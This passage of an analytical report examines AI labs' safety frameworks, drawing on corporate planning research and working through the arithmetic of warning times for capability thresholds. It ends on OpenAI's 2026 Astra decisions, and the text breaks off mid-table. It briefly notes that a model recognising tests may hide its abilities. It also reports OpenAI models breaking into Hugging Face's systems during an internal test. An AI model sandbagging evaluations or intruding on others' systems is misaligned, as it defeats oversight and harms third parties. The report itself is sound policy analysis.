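|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help stop it | Anthropic may loosen its rules after consulting governments |
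| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if this adds no meaningful risk, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival |
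| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google DeepMind may decide not to adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or all its rivals there have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, or to match its rivals |

Of the clauses that let a company lower its safeguards, OpenAI's sets the strictest conditions. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and keep its own safeguards above the rival's level. Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest because it doesn't specify how many developers must fall short or require the company to announce the change.

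All such clauses can fail when several labs rely on them at once. Suppose five labs have unguarded models that could help a terrorist, and the chance of an attack is 7 per cent. If one lab adds safeguards, the terrorist can use another lab's model, so the risk falls only to 6.5 per cent. If all five add them, it falls to 1 per cent. Each lab can truthfully claim that its own model makes little difference, but if they all act on that, none adds safeguards and the risk stays at 7 per cent. OpenAI's condition about adding no meaningful risk doesn't prevent this, because each lab would meet it.

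Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew exactly what the other labs were doing. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. When that happens, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, rather than the strong ones as before.

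The new clauses also don't require a delay in the case that Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safeguards and no significant lead over it. This omission matters now because the clauses apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met.

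## How formal planning performs in fast-changing industries

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times in three years, partly because its models and tests hadn't developed as it expected. Companies in other industries have had to plan under similar uncertainty, and two of the best-known writers on strategy argued for years about whether formal planning works in those conditions.

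### Mintzberg against Ansoff

Mintzberg thought formal planning made sense only if conditions stayed stable, or changed predictably, for long enough to carry out a strategy. It suits large firms with heavy investments and routine operations in mature industries, and his examples are airlines, retail banks and post offices. Elsewhere, a detailed plan can do harm by removing the flexibility a firm needs to learn. He also doubted that any formal technique could forecast a discontinuity, such as a new technology or a sudden rise in prices. Some people do foresee these, through intuition and close knowledge of the business.

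He thought that good strategies in research laboratories and high-technology firms often start low in the organisation and spread. Puyt and Antoniou (2026) report in *Perspectives in Strategy* that his favourite recent example comes from IKEA. A worker took the legs off a table because it wouldn't fit into a car. Somebody then realised that customers would have the same problem, and the company began selling furniture unassembled.

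An AI developer has to plan years ahead for data centres that cost billions, but its researchers may change direction after one surprising experiment. On Mintzberg's view, the company should plan its data centres formally and leave its research strategy much looser.

Ansoff, an early champion of formal planning, came to see a serious weakness in it. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms caught off guard by the oil crisis had modern planning systems. He thought planners were waiting for information good enough to put into a plan, and that by the time they could calculate an event's effect on profits, the firm might have no time left to respond.

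Ansoff advised firms to act on *weak signals*, early and vague signs of a large change. Managers may at first sense only that something is coming. Later they learn where it will come from, then what form it will take and when, then how they could respond, and finally what the response would be worth. Ansoff wanted firms to do a little at each stage. An oil refiner that heard rumours of trouble with its suppliers in 1971 couldn't have predicted an embargo, but it could have signed shorter contracts and designed its next refinery to handle several kinds of crude. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) built this into a system in which staff respond to signals as they arrive instead of waiting for the next annual plan.

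Mintzberg (1990), in *The design school*, criticised the idea that a chief executive should consciously think out a complete strategy. Ansoff replied the following year that learning by trial and error works only when a firm can learn faster than its surroundings change. Otherwise, he argued, the firm learns each lesson too late to use it and does better to think before it acts.

Ansoff was right that a firm can prepare for a surprise without forecasting it, but his system is less useful for deciding which signals matter. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, say that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss what they find as anomalies. Dismissing them is often reasonable, because most odd signals lead to nothing and the important ones are much easier to identify afterwards.

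Puyt and Antoniou say that nobody definitively settled the debate. By 1980, both men in the debate doubted that an annual plan could cope with sudden change, but they still disagreed about whether a formal procedure could help a firm notice a surprise and prepare for it.

### What the averages show

If Mintzberg was right, planning should help firms less in unstable industries, and might even hurt them. Researchers have tested this with *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many earlier studies.

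Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Miller and Cardinal (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance*, used 26 studies and found that firms that planned had higher growth and profitability on average. The benefit did not depend much on a firm's size, its capital intensity or the turbulence of its environment. Earlier studies had disagreed mainly because they used different methods.

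George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, with an average of 278 organisations per study. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, where 0.1 is considered small and 0.3 moderate. If both follow a bell curve, an organisation that plans more than most has about a 57 per cent chance of performing better than most.

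The link was strongest for effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieves its goals, and much weaker for efficiency. But organisations often choose their own goals, and one that picks easy goals will look effective. George and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support critics' claim that planning makes organisations inflexible. They didn't test the effect of turbulence, however, so their average can't show whether planning works as well in unstable industries as in stable ones.

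*Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023), the largest of these meta-analyses, used 183 samples and found that planning had a larger effect on performance in organisations facing high uncertainty, the opposite of what Mintzberg's argument predicts. The finding is fairly good but not conclusive evidence for Ansoff, because the size of the effect depended on how researchers had measured planning and performance. Manufacturers and larger firms also benefited more, so it is hard to say how much a software company with a few thousand employees would gain.

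All these results are correlations, and there are several ways they could mislead:

- Profitable firms can afford planning departments, so success may cause planning. Good managers may also produce both.
- In many studies, the same survey measured planning and performance. A manager who is proud of the company will probably rate both highly. In George and colleagues' analysis, the estimated link between formal planning and effectiveness in private American firms falls from about 0.4 to about 0.25 when researchers use more than one source of data.
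- Journals may prefer to publish studies in which planning works. One of the two statistical tests that George and colleagues ran for this found significant signs of it, and the other didn't.
- A firm that went bankrupt after a shock can't answer a survey about how well its plan worked.

"Turbulence" also covers very different kinds of change. A clothing company may face unpredictable demand every season for thirty years without going through anything like the oil crisis. A plan that helps it through an ordinary bad season might be useless after a sudden, permanent change in the whole business.

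### How the oil companies changed their plans

Grant and Cibin (1996), in *Strategy, structure and market turbulence*, describe how the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979–80 made a stable industry turbulent and forced the largest oil companies to redesign their strategies and management systems. In 2003 Robert Grant published a study of how planning had changed at eight of these companies, including Exxon, Shell and BP, based mainly on interviews with their planners and managers.

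All eight companies still planned formally, but they wrote very different plans and used them for different things:

| | Before the shocks | By the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Often ten years or more | Five years or less at most of the companies |
| Content | Detailed forecasts of demand and prices, with projects to match | Broad direction, a few assumptions, and targets for profit, costs and safety |
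| Authors | Large central planning departments | Managers of the business units, with a much smaller central staff |
| Main purpose | Deciding where to invest | Coordinating the units and holding their managers to targets |

The companies had stopped trying to predict oil prices in detail. Head office set targets and general guidelines, and each business unit worked out its own strategy and defended it in discussions with senior managers. Grant called this "planned emergence". It let strategies come from below, as Mintzberg expected.

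Managers made many of the biggest decisions outside the planning system. They bought companies, sold businesses and cut costs when an opportunity or a crisis came up, and the planners added the results to the next plan. The annual discussions may have helped managers make these decisions well, since everyone already knew what the company was trying to do. The new systems made companies more responsive, but Grant found little innovation or sophisticated analysis in them.

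Grant's findings give both sides some support. The companies gave up long, detailed forecasts, as Mintzberg would have advised. They also kept planning through two decades of unpredictable prices, presumably because they found it useful. But Grant studied only large companies that had survived, and he didn't compare the profits of those that planned differently, so he can't show that the new system was better than the old one.

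Anthropic's safety roadmap looks more like the oil companies' later plans than their earlier ones, because it has short horizons and Anthropic rewrites it often. OpenAI's four-year plan for aligning superintelligence was closer to the earlier plans, although it had far less detail.

### Computer firms that changed all the time

Oil companies had years to adjust to new prices, but computer firms in the 1990s had to replace their products constantly. In 1997, Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt published a study of six computer firms that were each developing several products at once. They compared the firms that did this well with those that struggled.

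Managers at the successful firms clearly defined a few things, mainly who was responsible for what and which projects came first. Developers could otherwise change their designs freely, and talked constantly with people on other projects. Firms with more rules found it hard to change course, while those with fewer became confused.

The successful firms explored the future with many cheap experiments. They built trial products, formed alliances with other companies and asked specialists to think about where the technology was going. Brown and Eisenhardt found that this worked better than committing to one detailed plan or simply reacting to events.

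These firms also made changes at regular intervals, for instance by starting a new product on a fixed schedule whether or not a competitor had forced them to. Staff knew when the next change was coming and got practice at making it. Anthropic's Risk Reports also follow a calendar, unlike its capability thresholds. A scheduled review takes place even if nobody has noticed a change, but reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with how fast the models improve.

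Six firms are a small sample, and a researcher who knows which ones are doing well may easily see good habits in them. But the results fit Grant's. In both industries, firms fixed a few targets and responsibilities and left most other decisions to people closer to the work.

### Scenario planning at Shell

Shell's planners began to doubt their own forecasts before the oil crisis. The company had a computerised system for planning six years ahead, from the oil well to the petrol pump, but it worked only if the future resembled the past. In the early 1970s a group around Pierre Wack, a French planner, started writing *scenarios*, which are several different accounts of how the future might unfold. Their method went roughly like this:

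1. Planners separate what is already bound to happen from what is really uncertain. Wack's example was the Ganges. If heavy monsoon rain falls at the top of the river, people can be sure that a flood will reach the cities downstream within days.
2. They study what the main players want and write a small number of consistent stories about the uncertain part. In 1972 Shell's planners asked what the oil-producing governments would do in their own interest. Several already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground and wait for a higher price.
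3. Managers test each plan and investment in every story. A refinery that makes money in only one of them is a gamble, and the company may prefer a smaller or more adaptable one.
4. Planners list early signs that one story is coming true, watch for them, and rewrite the scenarios every few years.

Planners don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, because managers would otherwise prepare only for the most likely one. Wack also warned against offering three scenarios that differ only in degree, because everybody picks the middle one and treats it as a forecast.

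The price of oil roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974. Shell's scenarios had described a world of scarce, expensive oil and explained why it was likely, though they hadn't predicted the war or the embargo that set off the increase. Shell became famous for having been ready. But that account comes largely from Wack and other Shell planners, and nobody can tell how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Even Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres had really acted on them.

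Arie de Geus, who later ran planning at Shell, thought the real purpose of planning was to change decision-makers' "mental models". Mintzberg reports this view approvingly and gives planners the same job himself, so he and Ansoff could both have accepted scenario planning. A manager who has already spent an afternoon arguing about a world of expensive oil should recognise it sooner when it arrives.

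Google DeepMind did a little scenario planning when it considered what would follow if some of its five assumptions about AI progress turned out to be false. A full scenario exercise would also test whether each safeguard would still work if progress suddenly sped up.

### Discovery-driven planning

Scenarios can leave managers well informed but unsure what to do next. In 1995, Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan proposed a more practical method in the *Harvard Business Review* to help companies with new ventures, where managers have to make many assumptions because they know little.

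One of their examples was Disney's park near Paris. Disney assumed that visitors would stay for four days, as they did at its other parks. The new park opened with only 15 rides, a third as many as the others had, and visitors could try them all in a day. The average guest stayed for two days, so the hotels earned much less than expected. If anyone had written down the four-day stay as an assumption, Disney could have questioned it cheaply before building the hotels.

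*Discovery-driven planning* starts from the result that would make the venture worthwhile, usually a profit, and works backwards to the assumptions that would have to be true. Managers list these assumptions and schedule checkpoints to test the most important ones as cheaply as they can before spending large sums. After each checkpoint, they update the whole plan and decide whether to go on, revise it or stop.

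For an invented example, take a lab that releases a model every eight weeks and wants outside biologists to attack each model's safeguards first. It has three weeks before each launch, two for testing and one for fixing whatever the biologists find. It thinks a proper test takes 400 hours. A biologist can spare ten hours a week, so the lab needs 20 of them. In April it plans to spend $5 million on a secure testing site, and before then it schedules three checkpoints:

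| Assumption | Cheap test | Date | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty qualified biologists will take part | Ask 60 of them | 31 January | 26 agree | Go on |
| Twenty hours each is enough to find the serious weaknesses | Give five biologists an old model with six known jailbreaks | 28 February | They find two; after a day's training, five new testers find five | Revise the plan to include training |
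| Staff can fix the weaknesses in a week | Ask staff to fix all six | 31 March | It takes three weeks | Stop before building the site |

Testing and fixing would take five weeks, but the lab has allowed three. It has spent perhaps $150,000 to learn this instead of $5 million. It has also learned that slow repairs are the real problem, which nobody suspected in January, so it can put the money into faster repairs.

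If an AI developer abandons a failed safety testing programme but keeps launching models, the danger remains, whereas a company that abandons a bad theme park loses only the park. A safety plan therefore needs to specify at the start of the year what the developer will do with its models if a safeguard doesn't work. For example, it might delay each launch by two weeks until repairs are faster.

The method can't protect against an assumption that nobody wrote down. In this case the lab also took for granted that new models would keep arriving eight weeks apart. If its research speeds up and they arrive every four weeks, the schedule will fail even if every checkpoint went well. For this reason, McGrath and MacMillan wanted managers to keep their list of assumptions up to date and to make somebody responsible for it. The support for their method comes mostly from individual cases, and there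 is much less evidence on whether firms that use it do better than similar firms that don't.

### Adaptive pathways

Water engineers have a related problem, because a flood barrier can take decades to plan and build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. If they build for the worst case now, they may waste a fortune. If they wait until they are sure, they may be too late. *Adaptive pathways* are plans that set out several possible sequences of action and specify in advance what would make people switch from one to another. The planners:

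1. Set a standard that must always hold, such as protecting a city against all but a one-in-a-thousand-year flood.
2. List the possible measures and estimate the conditions under which each would stop meeting the standard.
3. Draw a map of which measures could follow which, and mark any that would rule out others later.
4. Start with measures that are useful now and keep the later options open, for instance by reserving land for a second barrier.
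5. Choose *signposts*, the things they will measure, and *switch points*, the values at which work on the next measure has to begin.

A switch point has to come well before the old measure fails. If London's defences could cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and a new barrier took 20 years to build, work would have to start when the sea had risen 30 centimetres, assuming a rise of 1 centimetre a year. At 1.5 centimetres a year, work would have to start at 20 centimetres.

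England's Environment Agency uses this approach in Thames Estuary 2100, the plan it adopted in 2012 to protect London. It monitors conditions such as the sea level and the state of the defences, and regularly reviews the plan. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency expects to decide by 2040 what to do about the barrier.

A conditional commitment is a simple adaptive plan in which the developer changes course when its model reaches a capability threshold. Most AI developers have specified fewer of the later steps than the engineers did, since they often haven't decided what the next safeguard will be. A company can still use a plan that leaves out the next safeguard to tell that it needs to act, but not that it needs to start building something now.

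Adaptive plans also depend on someone being willing to change course when a threshold is reached. Even if a flood agency's engineers would rather postpone a barrier, they can't change the sea level, and the agency has no product launch that depends on the measurement. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses its own tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the threshold.

### How far the comparison goes

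An oil company in 1973 could only prepare for the embargo, because it had no control over the embargo itself or how quickly the price rose. An AI developer may itself produce the *capability jump* (a gain in AI ability much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that period) it has to plan for. It decides how large the next training run will be, how often to stop and test, and when to let staff or customers use the result, so it can make a surprise smaller as well as prepare for one.

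AI developers can slow work on their own models, which should make planning easier for them than for oil companies, as long as they are willing to do it. But a jump in capability usually brings new products and revenue, so the firm that needs more time also gains most from going ahead. If a rival makes the breakthrough, a developer is in much the same position as the oil companies were. It may have less time to prepare, since Shell's managers had been discussing expensive oil for about a year before prices rose.

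Oil companies could tell what had happened to them by looking up the price of oil. An AI lab has to test its model to find out what the model can do, and a model that recognises the tests may hide some of its abilities. If it does, the signposts in the lab's plan are much less useful, because nobody can tell whether they have been reached.

The research on planning also mostly measures whether firms reach their goals or make money, while safety plans are largely for the benefit of people outside the firm. A developer could plan well by that standard and still release something dangerous. The methods that worked best in other industries depend on mistakes doing little harm, too. The computer firms could drop a trial product that nobody wanted and learn from it. A lab can learn the same way from a classifier that fails in a test environment, but not from the theft of a model that can help people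 build weapons, so its checkpoints have to come before the model is worth stealing.

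## How much warning a capability threshold gives

*Warning time* is the time between learning that a threshold is near and reaching it. If building a safeguard takes longer than that, the developer has to stop or carry on without it. London's flood engineers can work out when to start a new barrier because they know roughly how fast the sea is rising and how long a barrier takes to build. An AI developer has to make the same calculation for its safeguards, but AI ability grows by multiples rather than small increments, and nobody knows exactly which level is dangerous.

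### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measured sudden advances in technology's history by how many years early they arrived. In its worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention has now taken it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, a jump of 95 years.

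Grace and colleagues (2020) examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these rested on patchy data or an unclear earlier trend. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century, and another five produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

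These counts don't show how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have had one. Even so, a technology's reputation for suddenness is a poor guide to whether it jumped. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, someone who worked on the study compared its results with another writer's list of technologies. The study had covered eight technologies on that list, nearly all listed as plausible big jumps, and had found jumps in three.

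The size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising.

AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress on the earlier trend, either in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. Ten years is far too coarse a measure for an AI lab, because a jump worth one year would be too small to be counted in the study and could still use up all the time the lab had to finish a safeguard. For AI, it makes more sense to measure capability jumps in months of progress on the earlier trend.

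### Surprises without a jump

A model can also surprise people even when its ability has risen smoothly. Suppose a skilled hacker charges $20,000 for a certain kind of attack, and the cost of doing it with AI halves every four months, from $80,000 to $40,000, then $20,000, then $10,000. For most of that year hardly anybody uses AI for the attack, and then most attackers switch within a few months. A lab would see the switch coming if it tracked the cost of AI attacks instead of counting them.

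How sudden an advance looks can depend heavily on the measure. With nuclear weapons, the energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar.

Other surprises come from poor measurement. When Anthropic reviewed its tests in 2024, some of them lacked techniques such as *best-of-N*, which means letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of single tries has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Testers who allowed only one try would therefore underestimate what the model could do for users who tried repeatedly and could recognise a good answer.

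The test questions may be faulty too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2 per cent of the questions on one mathematics test to 42 per cent on another. A model's score on a faulty test can stall while its ability keeps rising, and correcting the test can then make its ability appear to jump.

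A lab can deal with measurement errors by spending more on testing, and with practical thresholds by measuring something close to the harm. Neither will help much if ability itself jumps. In that case, the lab needs an earlier warning or a willingness to stop.

In 2023, Anthropic allowed for some measurement error. It would count a model as dangerous if further training, at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training, could make it dangerous. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check how existing ones were using it.

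### The arithmetic of warning

Suppose ability doubles every $D$ months and a safeguard takes $L$ months to build. During that time ability will double $L/D$ times, so the alarm has to sound at or below this fraction of the dangerous level:

$$\frac{1}{2^{L/D}}$$

If ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes twelve months to put in place, ability will double three times before the safeguard is ready, so the warning threshold has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. For instance, if a model would be dangerous once it could carry out hacking jobs that take an expert 160 hours, the warning threshold should be 20 hours.

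If ability starts doubling every two months, it will double six times in a year. To give a year's warning, a lab then has to set its warning threshold at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, or jobs of two and a half hours. A lab that leaves the threshold at 20 hours will get only six months' warning.

A one-off jump in ability shortens the warning by the time the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If ability doubles every four months, a fourfold jump removes eight months of warning. An alarm set at one-eighth of the dangerous level would normally give the lab twelve months. If the jump happens just before the model reaches that level, it takes the model to just under half the dangerous level, and the lab has four months left.

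Testing takes time as well. Suppose the lab tests every three months and waits a month for the results. In the worst case the model passes the alarm level just after a test, so nobody finds out for four months.

| Ability doubles every | One-off jump | Alarm level needed, ignoring test delay | Warning if the alarm stays at one-eighth | Warning after a four-month test delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
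| 4 months | None | 1/8 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 2 months | None | 1/64 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | Fourfold | 1/32 | 4 months | None |
| 2 months | Fourfold | 1/256 | 2 months | None; the results come two months late |

An alarm set as low as 1/256 of the dangerous level would go off for models that can barely do the task, and managers would soon learn to ignore it.

Building part of the safeguard in advance works better. Only the ratio of $L$ to $D$ matters, so halving the remaining work offsets a doubling of the pace. If engineers finish nine of the twelve months' work before any alarm, three months remain. Even if ability doubles every two months, an alarm at about a third of the dangerous level leaves enough time, not counting test delay.

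### What a sixfold buffer was worth

The same arithmetic works for the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first scaling policy, which called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The calculation needs a growth rate, and the current policy gives one as an illustration, not a measurement. In that example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold.

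At that rate, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months, and a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If a model crossed the warning line right after a quarterly test, the company would have just under seven months left when it ran the next test. That wouldn't be enough time for a safeguard that took a year to build.

But Anthropic chose the buffer so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests, not to allow time for building safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready after that, the company had promised to pause. A lab that is willing to pause needs only enough warning to notice the danger. When Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, it began to need much more warning, because it would have to build the safeguards in that time too.

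It had already moved to six-month tests and dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. If it had kept that figure, the buffer would have outlasted the six-month interval by just under four months at the illustrative rate. If progress had been twice as fast, the buffer would have lasted just under five months. A model could then have gone from below the warning line to dangerous between two scheduled tests, unless a test triggered by computing power had detected the change first.

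Anthropic explained that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". To set a threshold at a sixth of the dangerous level, staff would have to know how much effective compute a dangerous model takes, and they had never seen one. They relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk as long as ability rose fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. However, a lab needs a margin mostly in case progress isn't smooth, and a rough margin isn't good enough then.

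A lab may also go straight from one model to a much larger one, and tests halfway through training can mislead because the model hasn't yet had the later training that makes it useful. The 2023 policy acknowledged both problems and suggested that higher levels of danger might call for a test after every doubling.

### The zone of ambiguity

The formula assumes that somebody can tell when a model reaches the alarm level. By February 2026 Anthropic often couldn't, a problem it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But answering questions about biology isn't the same as making a weapon, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

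Stronger evidence has to come from laboratories. In one kind of trial, researchers give a model to some volunteers but not to others, and compare how well the two groups do the practical work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. It also found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Suppose a trial takes nine months and ability doubles every four months. By the end of the trial, the newest model will be almost five times as capable as the one tested. If the volunteers with the old model came close to making something dangerous, the lab can safely assume that the new one is at least as worrying. But if the old model gave them no help, the lab has learned very little about the new one, so slow trials can hardly ever show that a current model is safe.

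The threshold for automated AI research had a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One way to meet Anthropic's current definition is for AI to progress as far in one year as it did in two without much help from AI. Nobody can observe a full year of such progress until the year is over, so Anthropic counts expected progress as well as observed progress. This gives more warning but relies more on judgement.

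Meeting this threshold can also shorten the warning for all the others, because doubling the pace of progress halves the doubling time. If Anthropic was right in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, and met it because of pace, any alarm it had set using the older trend would give about half the intended warning.

People outside the company get less warning. A Risk Report may describe the situation 30 days before publication, and the next one may not appear for six months, so a reader could be relying on information that is seven months old. In that time, ability more than triples if it doubles every four months, and grows elevenfold if it doubles every two. Anthropic limits this delay by publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

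### Has progress been smooth?

The best evidence suggests that AI ability has risen fairly smoothly, but that the pace has changed. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seems to be *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

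Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. A faster steady rise can disrupt a plan as much as a sudden jump. A lab that had a seven-point buffer and expected the slower rate would have planned for fourteen months' warning but received only six.

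An acceleration in AI progress is hard to spot while it is happening. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in the index to April 2024. Growth in METR's measure, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Even with hindsight, the two measures give dates six months apart and different sizes for the change.

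Google DeepMind is the main example of steady progress. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. According to the news site Decrypt, the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. This fits the assumption in Google DeepMind's research plan that ability won't jump far ahead of the resources that go into it. But a bigger budget can still bring a model early, which leaves less time to build safeguards.

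In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to faster launches. Both accounts could be true, since AI may be helping a great deal while new ideas get harder to find, which would keep the index steady. Alternatively, the situation may have changed within a few weeks.

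METR found a stronger case for acceleration at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate of the trend was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Anyone who measures progress from released models alone may therefore overestimate how much time is left.

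### Planning with forecasts that miss

A lab has to put a doubling time into the formula, and its forecast will often be wrong. Someone who expected Epoch AI's index to keep rising by 6 points a year would have been 8 points too low after one year of reasoning models, an error equal to sixteen months of progress at the expected rate.

Smaller errors also matter when progress is fast. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research a couple of months before the earliest date it had suggested in February. That is very accurate compared with most corporate forecasts, but if ability doubles every two months, an error of that size means one fewer doubling in which to prepare.

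A lab that plans for the average forecast may get too little warning. Suppose it thinks ability is equally likely to double every two, four or six months, and its safeguard takes a year to build. The average is four months, so the lab sets its alarm at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every two months, a one-in-three chance, the alarm will come six months too late. An alarm at one sixty-fourth would leave enough time in all three cases, but if ability doubles every six months, it would come three years ahead, two years sooner than necessary. The lab has to weigh these two errors, and with a dangerous model a late alarm is usually worse.

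Forecasts are also more useful if somebody compares them with what happened. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would predict each model's abilities before training, including the chance of reaching the next safety level. It described these forecasts as a way to inform executives and the board, but the policy did not require staff to score them afterwards or to widen the buffer if they were repeatedly too low. Such a rule would be easy to add.

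### Acting when nobody can rule it out

When tests are inconclusive, a lab can add safeguards as soon as it can't rule out the danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This spares the lab from waiting for a nine-month trial while its models keep improving, and it requires staff who want to skip a safeguard to show that the model is safe.

Whether it is worth turning on a safeguard early depends mostly on what the safeguard costs. Suppose a set of classifiers costs $2 million a month and the lab turns it on a year before it is needed. The extra year costs $24 million. If a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, the extra year has to lower the chance of one by about a quarter of a percentage point to pay for itself. If the rule instead calls for a pause that costs $500 million a month, an extra year costs $6 billion and would have to lower the chance by 60 points.

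Labs are likely to accept a precautionary rule that requires them to add classifiers, but resist one that requires them to pause. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research, it didn't treat the threshold as crossed. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which took little effort and didn't require settling whether the threshold had been crossed.

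A precautionary alarm also gives less information. It goes off when a test stops being reassuring, which may happen long before the model is dangerous, and after that it can't show how much closer the next model is to being dangerous. Anthropic found that a lab that says it isn't sure doesn't easily persuade other companies and governments. For that reason, the slow trials are worth continuing even after the safeguards are on. Their results will come too late to decide what to do with the model they tested, but if they show that an old model was already dangerous, nobody has to argue about whether the new one is.

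## What the plans did when capabilities jumped in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act without knowing whether an unfinished model called Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Astra had done so well in hacking tests that the company couldn't rule it out. The month before, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking skills. The situation was the hardest test yet of the framework, which was sixteen months old.

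### What the 2025 framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level for cyberattacks if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

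OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before the release of a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI hadn't decided what the development safeguards would be, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

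OpenAI's promise to halt is weaker than it looks because it applies only until the company has *specified* the safeguards, which staff can do in a day even if building them takes months. Elsewhere in the framework, the company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but it judges for itself what is sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

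OpenAI had some warning. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it released its first model at the High level for cyberattacks in February, about six months before it found one that might be Critical. It strengthened its protections against misuse with each launch in between. But in August it was still working from the 2025 text, which called for a halt where it should have specified safeguards for the Critical level.

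### OpenAI's decisions from July to November

The table compares OpenAI's main decisions with that text. "Improvised" means the framework didn't provide for the step, not that the step was bad. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Compared with the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions | Improvised |
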